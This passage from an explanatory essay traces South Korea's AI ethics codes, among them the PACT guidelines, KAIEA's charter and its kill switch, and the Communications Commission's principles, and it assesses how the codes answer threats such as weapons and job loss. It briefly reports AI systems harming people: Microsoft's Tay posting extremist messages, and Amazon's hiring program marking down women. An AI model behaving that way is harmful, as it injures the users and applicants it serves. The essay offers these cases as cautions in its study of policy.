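Korean reactions were divided. KAIST said it would continue its partnership with Hanwha and its defence research, and it had signed an agreement with the army on advanced combat systems only the month before. Park Jae-hyuk was sceptical of the university, noting that it had removed news of the opening ceremony from its website and begun describing Hanwha Systems as just an "IT firm". Hanwha Systems objected to the charge that it made cluster munitions, which over a hundred countries, but not South Korea, have agreed to ban. A spokesman said that the group's holding company, Hanwha Corporation, made them. The letter's background note had named the group, but Walsh and others had blamed the subsidiary.

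Yang, a researcher at the state's Science and Technology Policy Institute, saw the protest as evidence that AI researchers deeply feared machines made to kill. But he noted that the United States, Russia and China were developing such machines, so restraint by one university would resolve little. He recommended that Korea work with other countries to discourage military AI comparable to weapons of mass destruction, and that governments consider a treaty against research that threatened human survival.

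### The gun on the border

The protesters also criticized Hanwha over the SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot that South Korea developed for the Demilitarized Zone on its border with North Korea and unveiled in 2007. The Future of Life Institute (2018), an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "a fully autonomous weapon". *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020), a study by two Korean policy researchers, also classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon. But in 2010 a spokesman for Samsung Techwin, which developed the gun before Hanwha bought the company, had said that the robot could watch for intruders automatically but could not fire at them automatically.

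Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "autonomous". If the term covers any weapon that can choose and attack people without a human deciding each attack, a gun with an automatic firing mode qualifies even if soldiers never use that mode. If it covers only the way an army uses a weapon, the same gun may not qualify. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the SGR-A1 has such a mode, which outsiders cannot check because they cannot inspect a gun on a closed border. Even if a human must approve each attack, a guard who has only a few seconds to decide may do little more than agree with the machine's choice of target.

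Hwang and Park found it ironic that Korean ethics codes dealt fairly well with lethal AI weapons while the country had been developing an armed robot since 2006. They suggested this might be because the codes were voluntary, and expected competition between military powers to make rules on these weapons hard to carry out anyway.

### The June guidelines and the PACT principles

In June 2018 the science ministry, NIA and the Information Culture Forum issued the Ethical Guidelines for the Intelligent Information Society, together with a short charter. The forum was a group of 25 experts from universities, research institutes and the private sector who had worked on the subject for about two years with the ministry's support. Yang, who dates the guidelines to April, says they aimed to prevent harm, encourage the industry to regulate itself and strengthen the position of users.

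The charter is a general declaration, while the guidelines set out four principles, three kinds of addressee and 38 detailed instructions. Hwang and Park describe the June text as having six chapters, on subjects such as human dignity, the sharing of benefits, malfunction, discrimination and people's ability to use AI. These chapters are probably the charter's articles, since the guidelines are structured differently.

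Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, had set out a draft in 2017 and gave several reasons for having such rules. Accidents had already happened, and films such as *Her* suggested others to prepare for. He saw AI ethics as a continuation of internet ethics, which had mostly tried to repair harm after it happened, and he wanted to start earlier this time. He also argued that countries and companies were competing to set international standards, and that Korean firms would suffer if others wrote them all.

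The initials of the four principles spell PACT. In Kim's draft they read roughly as follows:

- **Publicness:** people should share the benefits of intelligent technology widely, for the sake of all humankind.
- **Accountability:** every member of society carries some responsibility for the changes the technology brings, so there must be a clear division of responsibility and everyone must fulfil their social duties.
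- **Controllability:** people must be able to manage AI safely and restrain it when necessary.
- **Transparency:** because outsiders cannot easily judge a highly intelligent system, those involved must be open about it at every stage.

The guidelines apply to developers, who make a system; suppliers, who commission it or bring it to market; and users. Each group has duties under each principle. The commission's briefing describes these duties as they appear in the 2017 draft, which differs from the final text in some details.

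| Principle | Developer | Supplier | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicness | Exclude sources of discrimination; ensure access for vulnerable people | Commission and supply products with good intentions and in the public interest | Help to improve products; follow a consumer code of conduct |
| Accountability | Share responsibility from development to use; keep exchanging information and updating the technology | Share responsibility for social harm; set rules for compensation | Know one's ethical responsibility for the results of use; follow instructions |
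| Controllability | Study exceptional situations; build in technical controls | Find risks in distribution; verify safety | Learn the information provided for use |
| Transparency | Share necessary data in an emergency; develop no technology for concealment | Tell users about risks; provide training and manuals | Know the right to demand an explanation; report faults and side effects |

The 38 guidelines are divided among these twelve combinations, with about three for each. Yang adds that the forum arranged them by stage, from developing a technology to using it. The guidelines for users are less demanding than the others, and one is a right as well as a duty, since it lets users ask the developer or supplier to explain how a particular service works.

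### A government with several roles

In *Seoul PACT* (2019), Kim Myung-joo defended the guidelines' design. He argued that most codes elsewhere addressed developers, which was too narrow for a society in which everyone would deal with AI. He also argued that those codes began with so many principles that an organisation could not easily tell which rules applied to it. His alternative was to begin with four principles and three basic roles, then let each organisation combine the duties of the roles it held.

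His example was the Korean government, which was preparing to use AI in its online services. A ministry might, for instance, build a program to answer the public's questions about welfare benefits. As a developer, the ministry must exclude sources of discrimination and build in a way to stop the program. As a supplier, it must check the program's safety, warn the public of its risks and decide how to compensate anyone harmed by a wrong answer. If its own officials also use the program, the ministry has users' duties too, and the officials must learn the program's instructions and report its faults. If the ministry buys the program from a contractor instead, the contractor has the developer's duties and the ministry has those of a supplier and user.

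This neatly produces rules for bodies the drafters never considered, and it prevents a ministry from escaping a supplier's duties by calling itself a user. But several of the duties work because different people hold them. For example, a user demands an explanation and a developer has to give it. If one ministry is developer, supplier and user at once, its officials would be demanding explanations from their own colleagues, and only the public would be left to press for one.

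The public may not be able to do so. If an official uses a program to decide on benefits, the official is the user, and an applicant the program turns down has no role in the scheme. Neither does the loan applicant in Han's example. These applicants would benefit most from the right to an explanation, but the table gives it to users.

### Few principles, many addressees

Four principles are easier to remember and apply than the longer lists of the time. The Asilomar principles, agreed on by an international group of researchers in California in 2017, included thirteen under ethics and values alone. If anyone found four principles too vague, Kim could also reply that the 38 guidelines supplied the detail.

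That reply does not fully answer a criticism from the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body. In an October 2018 study, the institute objected that the guidelines and charter, like the earlier robot charter, stated only general norms, and it called for separate treatment of self-driving cars, medical AI, automated financial advice and lethal autonomous weapons. Kim's method adjusts duties to an organisation's role but takes no account of what its system does. It gives the suppliers of a music recommender and a surgical robot the same instruction to verify safety, although poor verification could kill someone only in the case of the robot.

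There is good reason to address users. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours because it had begun to produce sexist and extremist messages, learned partly from the people talking to it. Developers could have protected it better, but users were also responsible. However, a company may use the user's duties as an excuse. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway divider in March 2018 and its driver died, Tesla stressed that his hands had been off the wheel for the last six seconds. It did not disclose why the car had failed to recognise the divider. Under PACT the driver should have followed the instructions, but Tesla should also have shared what it knew. Tesla could publicise the driver's lapse on its own, but his family needed some means of making the company disclose its information.

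The guidelines were not binding, because the drafters wanted self-regulation. That does no harm for some of the duties, such as the consumer's duty to read manuals, which it would be absurd to require by law. The lack of legal force matters much more for duties that cost money or expose a company to blame, such as paying compensation, testing for safety and handing over data after an accident. The sums involved can be large. In 2013 an automated trading system at the Korean brokerage Hanmag lost 46 billion won in two minutes, selling products worth 16 million won for 250,000 won, and the firm collapsed. Under a voluntary guideline, people who lose money in such a case have no claim against anyone.

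KAIST had no legal duty to answer Walsh either, but the foreign researchers could withhold collaboration the university wanted, and it gave its assurance within days. Companies that ignored PACT faced no similar threat. To add some pressure, Yang suggested that companies turn their charters into concrete plans based on the ministry's guidelines. Yang also suggested that the state could certify safe systems, perhaps letting firms choose what the certificate covered. Certification would give customers a reason to prefer a careful supplier, but firms that could choose the criteria would be likely to pick ones they could meet. Legal duties on transparency, safety and accountability came only with the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to the OECD's policy database, the act covers high-risk and generative AI.

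The government put money into one of the four principles. Its AI research strategy of May 2018, worth 2.2 trillion won, included work on detecting when a self-learning system strays from its goal and stopping it, and on building ethical norms into systems from the design stage. This gave engineers funds to look for the controls that developers were supposed to install, although most of the strategy concerned core technology, training specialists and helping start-ups.

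### The guideline for government

In December 2018 the Korean Internet Ethics Association and NIA produced a separate guideline for the use of AI in government. The association had studied the subject for the interior ministry that year. The guideline was meant to address problems that might arise as officials carried out a 2017 plan for "intelligent government". Hwang and Park classify its twenty articles, arranged in ten chapters, as covering the purposes for which officials may use AI, responsibility for its results, human control, the handling of data, discrimination, malfunction and continued supervision after a service starts.

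Two provisions partly help the applicant whom Kim's three roles leave out. Officials should be able to explain the algorithm, and people should be able to find out whether a service uses AI. In practice, people need the second provision first, because someone who mistakes a program's decision for an official's will not think to ask how the program works.

Sung and Hwang had asked the government in 2017 to settle such questions before its offices came to depend on AI, and with the December text it had at least begun to. The government had less excuse for leaving these rules voluntary than it had with private companies. Officials could not argue that binding their own offices would stifle an industry, and a ministry can instruct its staff without waiting for parliament. Hwang and Park still count the text among the codes that nobody had to follow.

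## The Korea AI Ethics Association's charter and the other codes of 2019

In October 2019 the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association (KAIEA), a private body, published a Charter of Artificial Intelligence Ethics with 37 articles in five chapters. By the end of the year the Korea Communications Commission, the transport ministry and the cabinet had each added a code, bringing South Korea's total to seven. Two researchers checked the seven codes against the dangers people feared from AI.

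### KAIEA's charter

KAIEA aimed to recognise the harmful effects and risks of AI and find ways to respond. It could not instruct officials, as a ministry could, or engineers, as Kakao could, so its charter depended on persuasion. A year later, when Lee Chung-ho was KAIEA's chairman, APF Canada (2020), a foundation that promotes ties with Asia, announced that it and KAIEA would work together on worldwide guidelines for AI ethics.

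Hwang and Park, who compared the Korean codes in 2020, sorted the provisions by subject. For KAIEA's charter the result was as follows.

| Subject | Articles |
|---|---|
| Benefit and happiness of humankind | 1 |
| Human dignity | 2 |
| Final control by humans | 4, 6, 7 |
| Limits on the purposes of AI | 8, 22, 33 |
| Explainable algorithms | 11 |
| Malfunction and danger | 12, 16 |
| Discrimination | 13 |
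| Ethical use of data | 13, 14, 30 |
| Monitoring after release | 19 |
| Division of responsibility | 21, 23, 35 |
| Telling people that AI is in use | 29 |
| Continuing discussion among those affected | 31 |
| Sharing the benefits with all of society | 36, 37 |

Final control means that a person's decision takes precedence over the machine's judgment, and that AI remains a tool for supporting human choices. The limits on AI's purposes are meant to keep anyone from using it to injure or kill people. KAIEA put such limits in three chapters, evidently because it did not want to leave the matter to a single group. Makers, sellers and managers are all supposed to keep checking a product for defects after its release, because a product that learns may change in unintended ways, and each party's legal responsibility should be clear before an accident leads to a dispute.

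Much of this had already appeared in the PACT guidelines and the 2018 guideline for government. KAIEA's main addition was to extend to private products the government guideline's rule that people should be able to find out whether AI is in use. A loan applicant, to whom PACT assigned no role, could then learn that a program was involved, if applying for a loan counts as using a service. Hwang and Park add that such notices should also reach elderly and disabled people, for instance through voice guidance and simple instructions.

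Jeon Chang-bae, who handled KAIEA's press enquiries in 2020, now chairs the International AI Ethics Association and still defends voluntary guidelines. In December 2026 Jeon told the news site Pressian that nobody faces a penalty for ignoring them, but that they let people discuss dangers in advance, help companies improve their products and make users aware of what can go wrong. Jeon wanted laws for whatever guidelines could not prevent. On this view, a charter like KAIEA's is a step towards legislation and should be judged by whether legislation follows.

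### The kill switch

KAIEA also made a "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down, an essential element of AI. It reasoned that AI can learn by itself, and not necessarily towards the goal its makers intended. An engineer can look for the faulty instruction in an ordinary program and correct it, but a program that has learned the wrong lesson from its data may not contain one. Until somebody understands what it has learned, the safest course may be to stop it.

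The idea had precedents in Korea. Kim Yun-Myung had proposed a shutdown switch in 2016, and under PACT developers were supposed to build technical controls into their systems. In July 2019 the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade body separate from the similarly named KAIEA, held a forum on ethics and education. Its joint declaration, which 72 companies joined, called on every firm to equip its products with controls that could immediately remove a danger in an emergency. The Center for Research Ethics Information reprints the text. Part of the industry had therefore endorsed such controls three months before KAIEA asked for them, which made KAIEA's demand easier to accept but also less of a change.

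An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it. Hwang and Park describe a recruitment program that Amazon began building in 2014 from ten years of its own hiring data. The program marked down applications containing words such as "women" and favoured verbs that men used more often. Amazon noticed the problem in 2015, tried to repair the program, and gave up in 2018 because it could not predict what other groups the program might discriminate against. Amazon had no difficulty turning the program off, but if nobody had compared how it treated men and women, it would have gone on rejecting applicants.

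Stopping a system can also be dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane. A kill switch, like the automatic pause that helped in the flash crash of 2010, needs preparation: a measure of when the system has strayed, a person or device to watch that measure, and a safe state to stop in. Article 19, on monitoring after release, may therefore have mattered more than the switch.

### The Communications Commission's seven principles

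On 11 November 2019 the Korea Communications Commission, which regulated broadcasting and telecommunications, published principles for a user-centred intelligent information society. It wrote them with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, which had complained a year earlier that Korean codes were too general. The seven principles are people-centred services, transparency and explainability, responsibility, safety, non-discrimination, participation, and privacy and data governance.

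The commission went further than Kakao had in 2018 on two points. Kakao had promised to guard only against "intentional" discrimination, but the commission wanted everyone to minimise discriminatory elements at every stage of developing and using an algorithm. The second point was explanations. The commission allowed for a firm's legitimate interests, much as Kakao had, when the firm prepares general information about a service with a major effect on users. But if a service has harmed a user's basic rights, the firm must be able to explain the main factors behind the prediction, recommendation or decision, and the commission did not repeat that allowance there.

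This second duty applies only after a right has been harmed, but a customer who suspects discrimination often needs the explanation to find out whether that has happened. A firm could therefore refuse to explain on the ground that the customer had shown no harm. An independent body with access to the system could solve this problem, but the commission proposed only regular channels for users' opinions and a council in which members of the information society would continue the discussion.

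The preparatory research took place in a forum on users in 2018. The companies consulted before publication included Google, Facebook, Netflix, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and the three main Korean telephone companies. The result was stricter than Kakao's own charter, which is some reason to doubt that the companies softened the text. Samsung published its own AI principles in 2019. The year before, it had become the first Korean company to join the Partnership on AI, an international consortium, and it planned to work on safety, fairness and AI's effects on society, including disputes over jobs lost to automation.

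Shin & Kim (2019), a Seoul law firm, noted that the commission would present the principles at an international conference on "Trustworthy AI" in December. In a Korean version of the note, the firm advised companies developing AI to track how the commission made the principles more concrete. Unlike a private association's charter, a regulator's voluntary principles give companies a hint about future rules.

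### Rules for self-driving cars

The transport ministry's December 2019 draft ethics guidelines for self-driving cars had 29 articles in six chapters. They were much closer to what the Development Institute had asked for in 2018, because they dealt with one kind of machine. The ministry was preparing for "level 3" cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may need the driver to take over. An act to promote and support self-driving vehicles was due to take effect in May 2020, and Korea was to allow level 3 cars from that July.

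The handover makes responsibility hard to settle. If a car alerts its driver to take over two seconds before a collision, the maker can argue that the driver reacted too slowly, while the driver can argue that the warning came too late. The ministry put provisions on responsibility in four of the six chapters. It also included provisions on data and security, which an investigator would need to learn what the car had detected and when.

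The ministry also wanted cars to put human life before animals and property, and to minimise the losses from an accident. Few people would object to the first rule, but it does not settle cases in which every choice would kill someone, such as swerving into one pedestrian to avoid several. A ban on discrimination prevents a car from choosing its victim by age or sex, but does not settle whether it should hit one person to spare several. The rule on minimising losses suggests that it should. Most people in the surveys Han Sang-ki had cited in 2016 agreed, but not when they imagined buying the car themselves.

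### The OECD principles and the national strategy

In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a set of AI principles. Min Won-ki, a vice-minister at South Korea's science ministry, had chaired the expert group that prepared them. The OECD's recommendations to governments included a fair transition for workers as AI spread, with training and support for people who lost their jobs. The Korean codes published that autumn contained no comparable provisions for workers.

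The national AI strategy, which the government announced at a cabinet meeting under President Moon Jae-in on 17 December 2019, did mention work. According to the Center for Research Ethics Information, the government had four broad aims: to lead the world in AI chips and build AI centres around the country; to teach AI to people of every age and occupation; to turn its online services into an "intelligent government"; and to achieve "people-centred AI". The government predicted economic gains of up to 455 trillion won and a rise to tenth place in the world for quality of life by 2030.

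Under the aim of people-centred AI, the government planned a stronger safety net for workers, including wider social insurance, and measures on AI ethics. From 2020 the ethics measures would improve defences against cyber attacks, coordinate ministries against deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI), and set up quality controls to verify that AI was reliable and safe. The government also planned a national ethics standard for 2020, consistent with the OECD's work, and ethics teaching from 2021, with separate lessons for developers and for students and other users.

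This was more practical than the single task on law and ethics in the 2016 plan. Verification in particular would let officials check whether a product met a principle. The government also turned the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution into its national committee on AI, so one body would oversee both the industrial targets and the precautions. If they conflicted, the committee would have to weigh a numerical target against precautions that had no figures attached.

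### Seven codes and seven threats

Hwang and Park, who worked at the Korea Institute of Public Administration, wanted to know how well these codes addressed the dangers of AI. They searched news articles, reports and academic studies, mostly from 2016 onwards, and identified seven threats in three groups. They put discrimination and the ranking of human lives under AI's value judgments; lethal weapons, cyber attacks and intrusion into privacy under malicious use; and job losses and the exclusion of people who cannot easily use digital devices under human alienation. For the threat of exclusion, they cited an NIA survey in which elderly Koreans had about half the average person's ability to use computers and phones.

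They then collected seven codes: the 2007 draft robot charter, Kakao's charter, the June 2018 guidelines, the December 2018 guideline for government, KAIEA's charter, the Communications Commission's principles and the self-driving guidelines. They found fourteen topics in these codes, the thirteen in the table above plus helping people learn to use AI. KAIEA's charter covered every topic except the last, more than any other code.

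Finally, they matched the topics to the threats. Where a topic called for a response to a threat, they marked whether the codes contained a suitable one. Their marks add up as follows.

| Threat | Topics with a suitable response | Topics where a response was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI | 3 | 3 |
| Ranking of human lives | 2 | 1 |
| Lethal AI weapons | 3 | 0 |
| AI-based cyber attacks | 3 | 2 |
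| Intrusion into privacy | 2 | 3 |
| Loss of jobs | 0 | 3 |
| Exclusion of people with weak digital skills | 2 | 3 |

Hwang and Park found that the codes had a suitable response to weapons under every topic where they looked for one, and none at all to the loss of jobs. They considered the other five threats fairly well covered, despite the number of gaps. Many of these gaps were missing reasons. For example, a company might find an instruction to avoid discrimination but no statement that discrimination offends human dignity. Hwang and Park thought such reasons would allow the codes to become binding, because the constitution protects dignity and other basic rights. That is too hopeful, since parliament and the courts decide what binds a company, and a better preamble does not make a voluntary code binding.

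The good result on weapons is less solid than it looks. Only three of the seven codes limited what people may use AI for: the draft robot charter, the guideline for government services and KAIEA's charter. None of them was written for the army or for arms manufacturers. Hwang and Park contrasted the result with the armed robot on the border. They also doubted that a treaty could do better, because AI weapons come in many shapes and sizes, they would be harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear weapons, and even a captured drone might not reveal its owner. These are reasons to expect cheating, but a ban that some governments evade could still deter open sales and university research.

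Their method shows whether certain words appear in a document, but not whether the instructions are precise, whether anyone follows them, or how serious each threat is. It also depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the text. They linked human control to cyber attacks but not to weapons, although the quarrel over KAIST had been about human control of weapons. Probably because they had sorted only the short charter, they listed no provision on the division of responsibility for the June 2018 guidelines, although accountability is a PACT principle. Fifteen of KAIEA's 37 articles appear under no topic. With only seven codes, a few such decisions can change the results considerably.

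These choices affect the finding on jobs least, because the codes contain so little on the subject to classify. Even a generous reader would have to stretch general phrases about happiness and shared benefits to find an answer about jobs in them.

### Is job loss a matter for an ethics code?

Hwang and Park considered the objection that an AI ethics code should not address job losses. One company may think it immoral to replace a hundred workers with a single AI system, while another thinks it a reasonable business decision, and on this view a code that took sides would be making economic policy. Hwang and Park replied that codes elsewhere treated changes in the labour market as a question of fairness and sustainability, citing a 2019 international survey of 84 AI codes by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They added that unemployment across a whole society could threaten both the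 market economy and democracy.

The survey shows that other authors thought the subject belonged in a code, but not that a code can do much about it. A developer can test a program for bias before selling it, but cannot find work for the cashiers whom the program's buyers dismiss. A firm that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that does. Insurance, retraining and taxes, which are the state's responsibility, are better suited to the problem.

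A code could still reasonably set expectations for employers, such as early notice, consultation with staff, and retraining before dismissal. The nearest Korean example is the July 2019 declaration of the 72 companies, which was not among the seven codes. In it, the companies accepted duties on safety, bias and explanation, but on jobs they gave the duty to the people likely to lose them, telling individuals to prepare for changes in their occupations by learning what they were good at and acquiring new digital skills.

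Hwang and Park also addressed the more optimistic reply that technology has always created jobs as well as destroyed them. They expected the coming shock to be larger than any before it, and pointed out that the first people to lose their work would mostly be poor and difficult to retrain for highly technical jobs. The size of the shock was a guess in 2020, as they partly admitted. But their point about poor workers and retraining holds even if the total number of jobs stays the same, since a 55-year-old truck driver gains little from an opening for a data engineer.

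They overstated their case when they concluded that Korean society was not prepared for job loss "at all" and that measures to support people who lost their jobs were not even under discussion. The 2016 plan had tasks on automation and the safety net, Kim Yun-Myung had proposed a robot tax and a basic income, and the December 2019 strategy included a promise of wider social insurance. A study of ethics codes cannot measure how well a country has prepared its welfare system, but it does show that Korean institutions left job loss out of their codes on AI, although nine in ten people in the 2017 poll had expected it.

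### After 2019

The science ministry issued the promised national standards in December 2020. According to Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*, the draft had three basic principles and ten core requirements, all voluntary. In August 2026 the government replaced the 2020 standards with new principles under the AI Basic Act, which had taken effect that January. The preface to the new principles lists changes in jobs as a current problem. The new principles also lack legal force, as The Korea Times noted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). Kim Myung-joo, who had devised PACT, later became head of the state's AI Safety Institute, a post he still held in September 2026.
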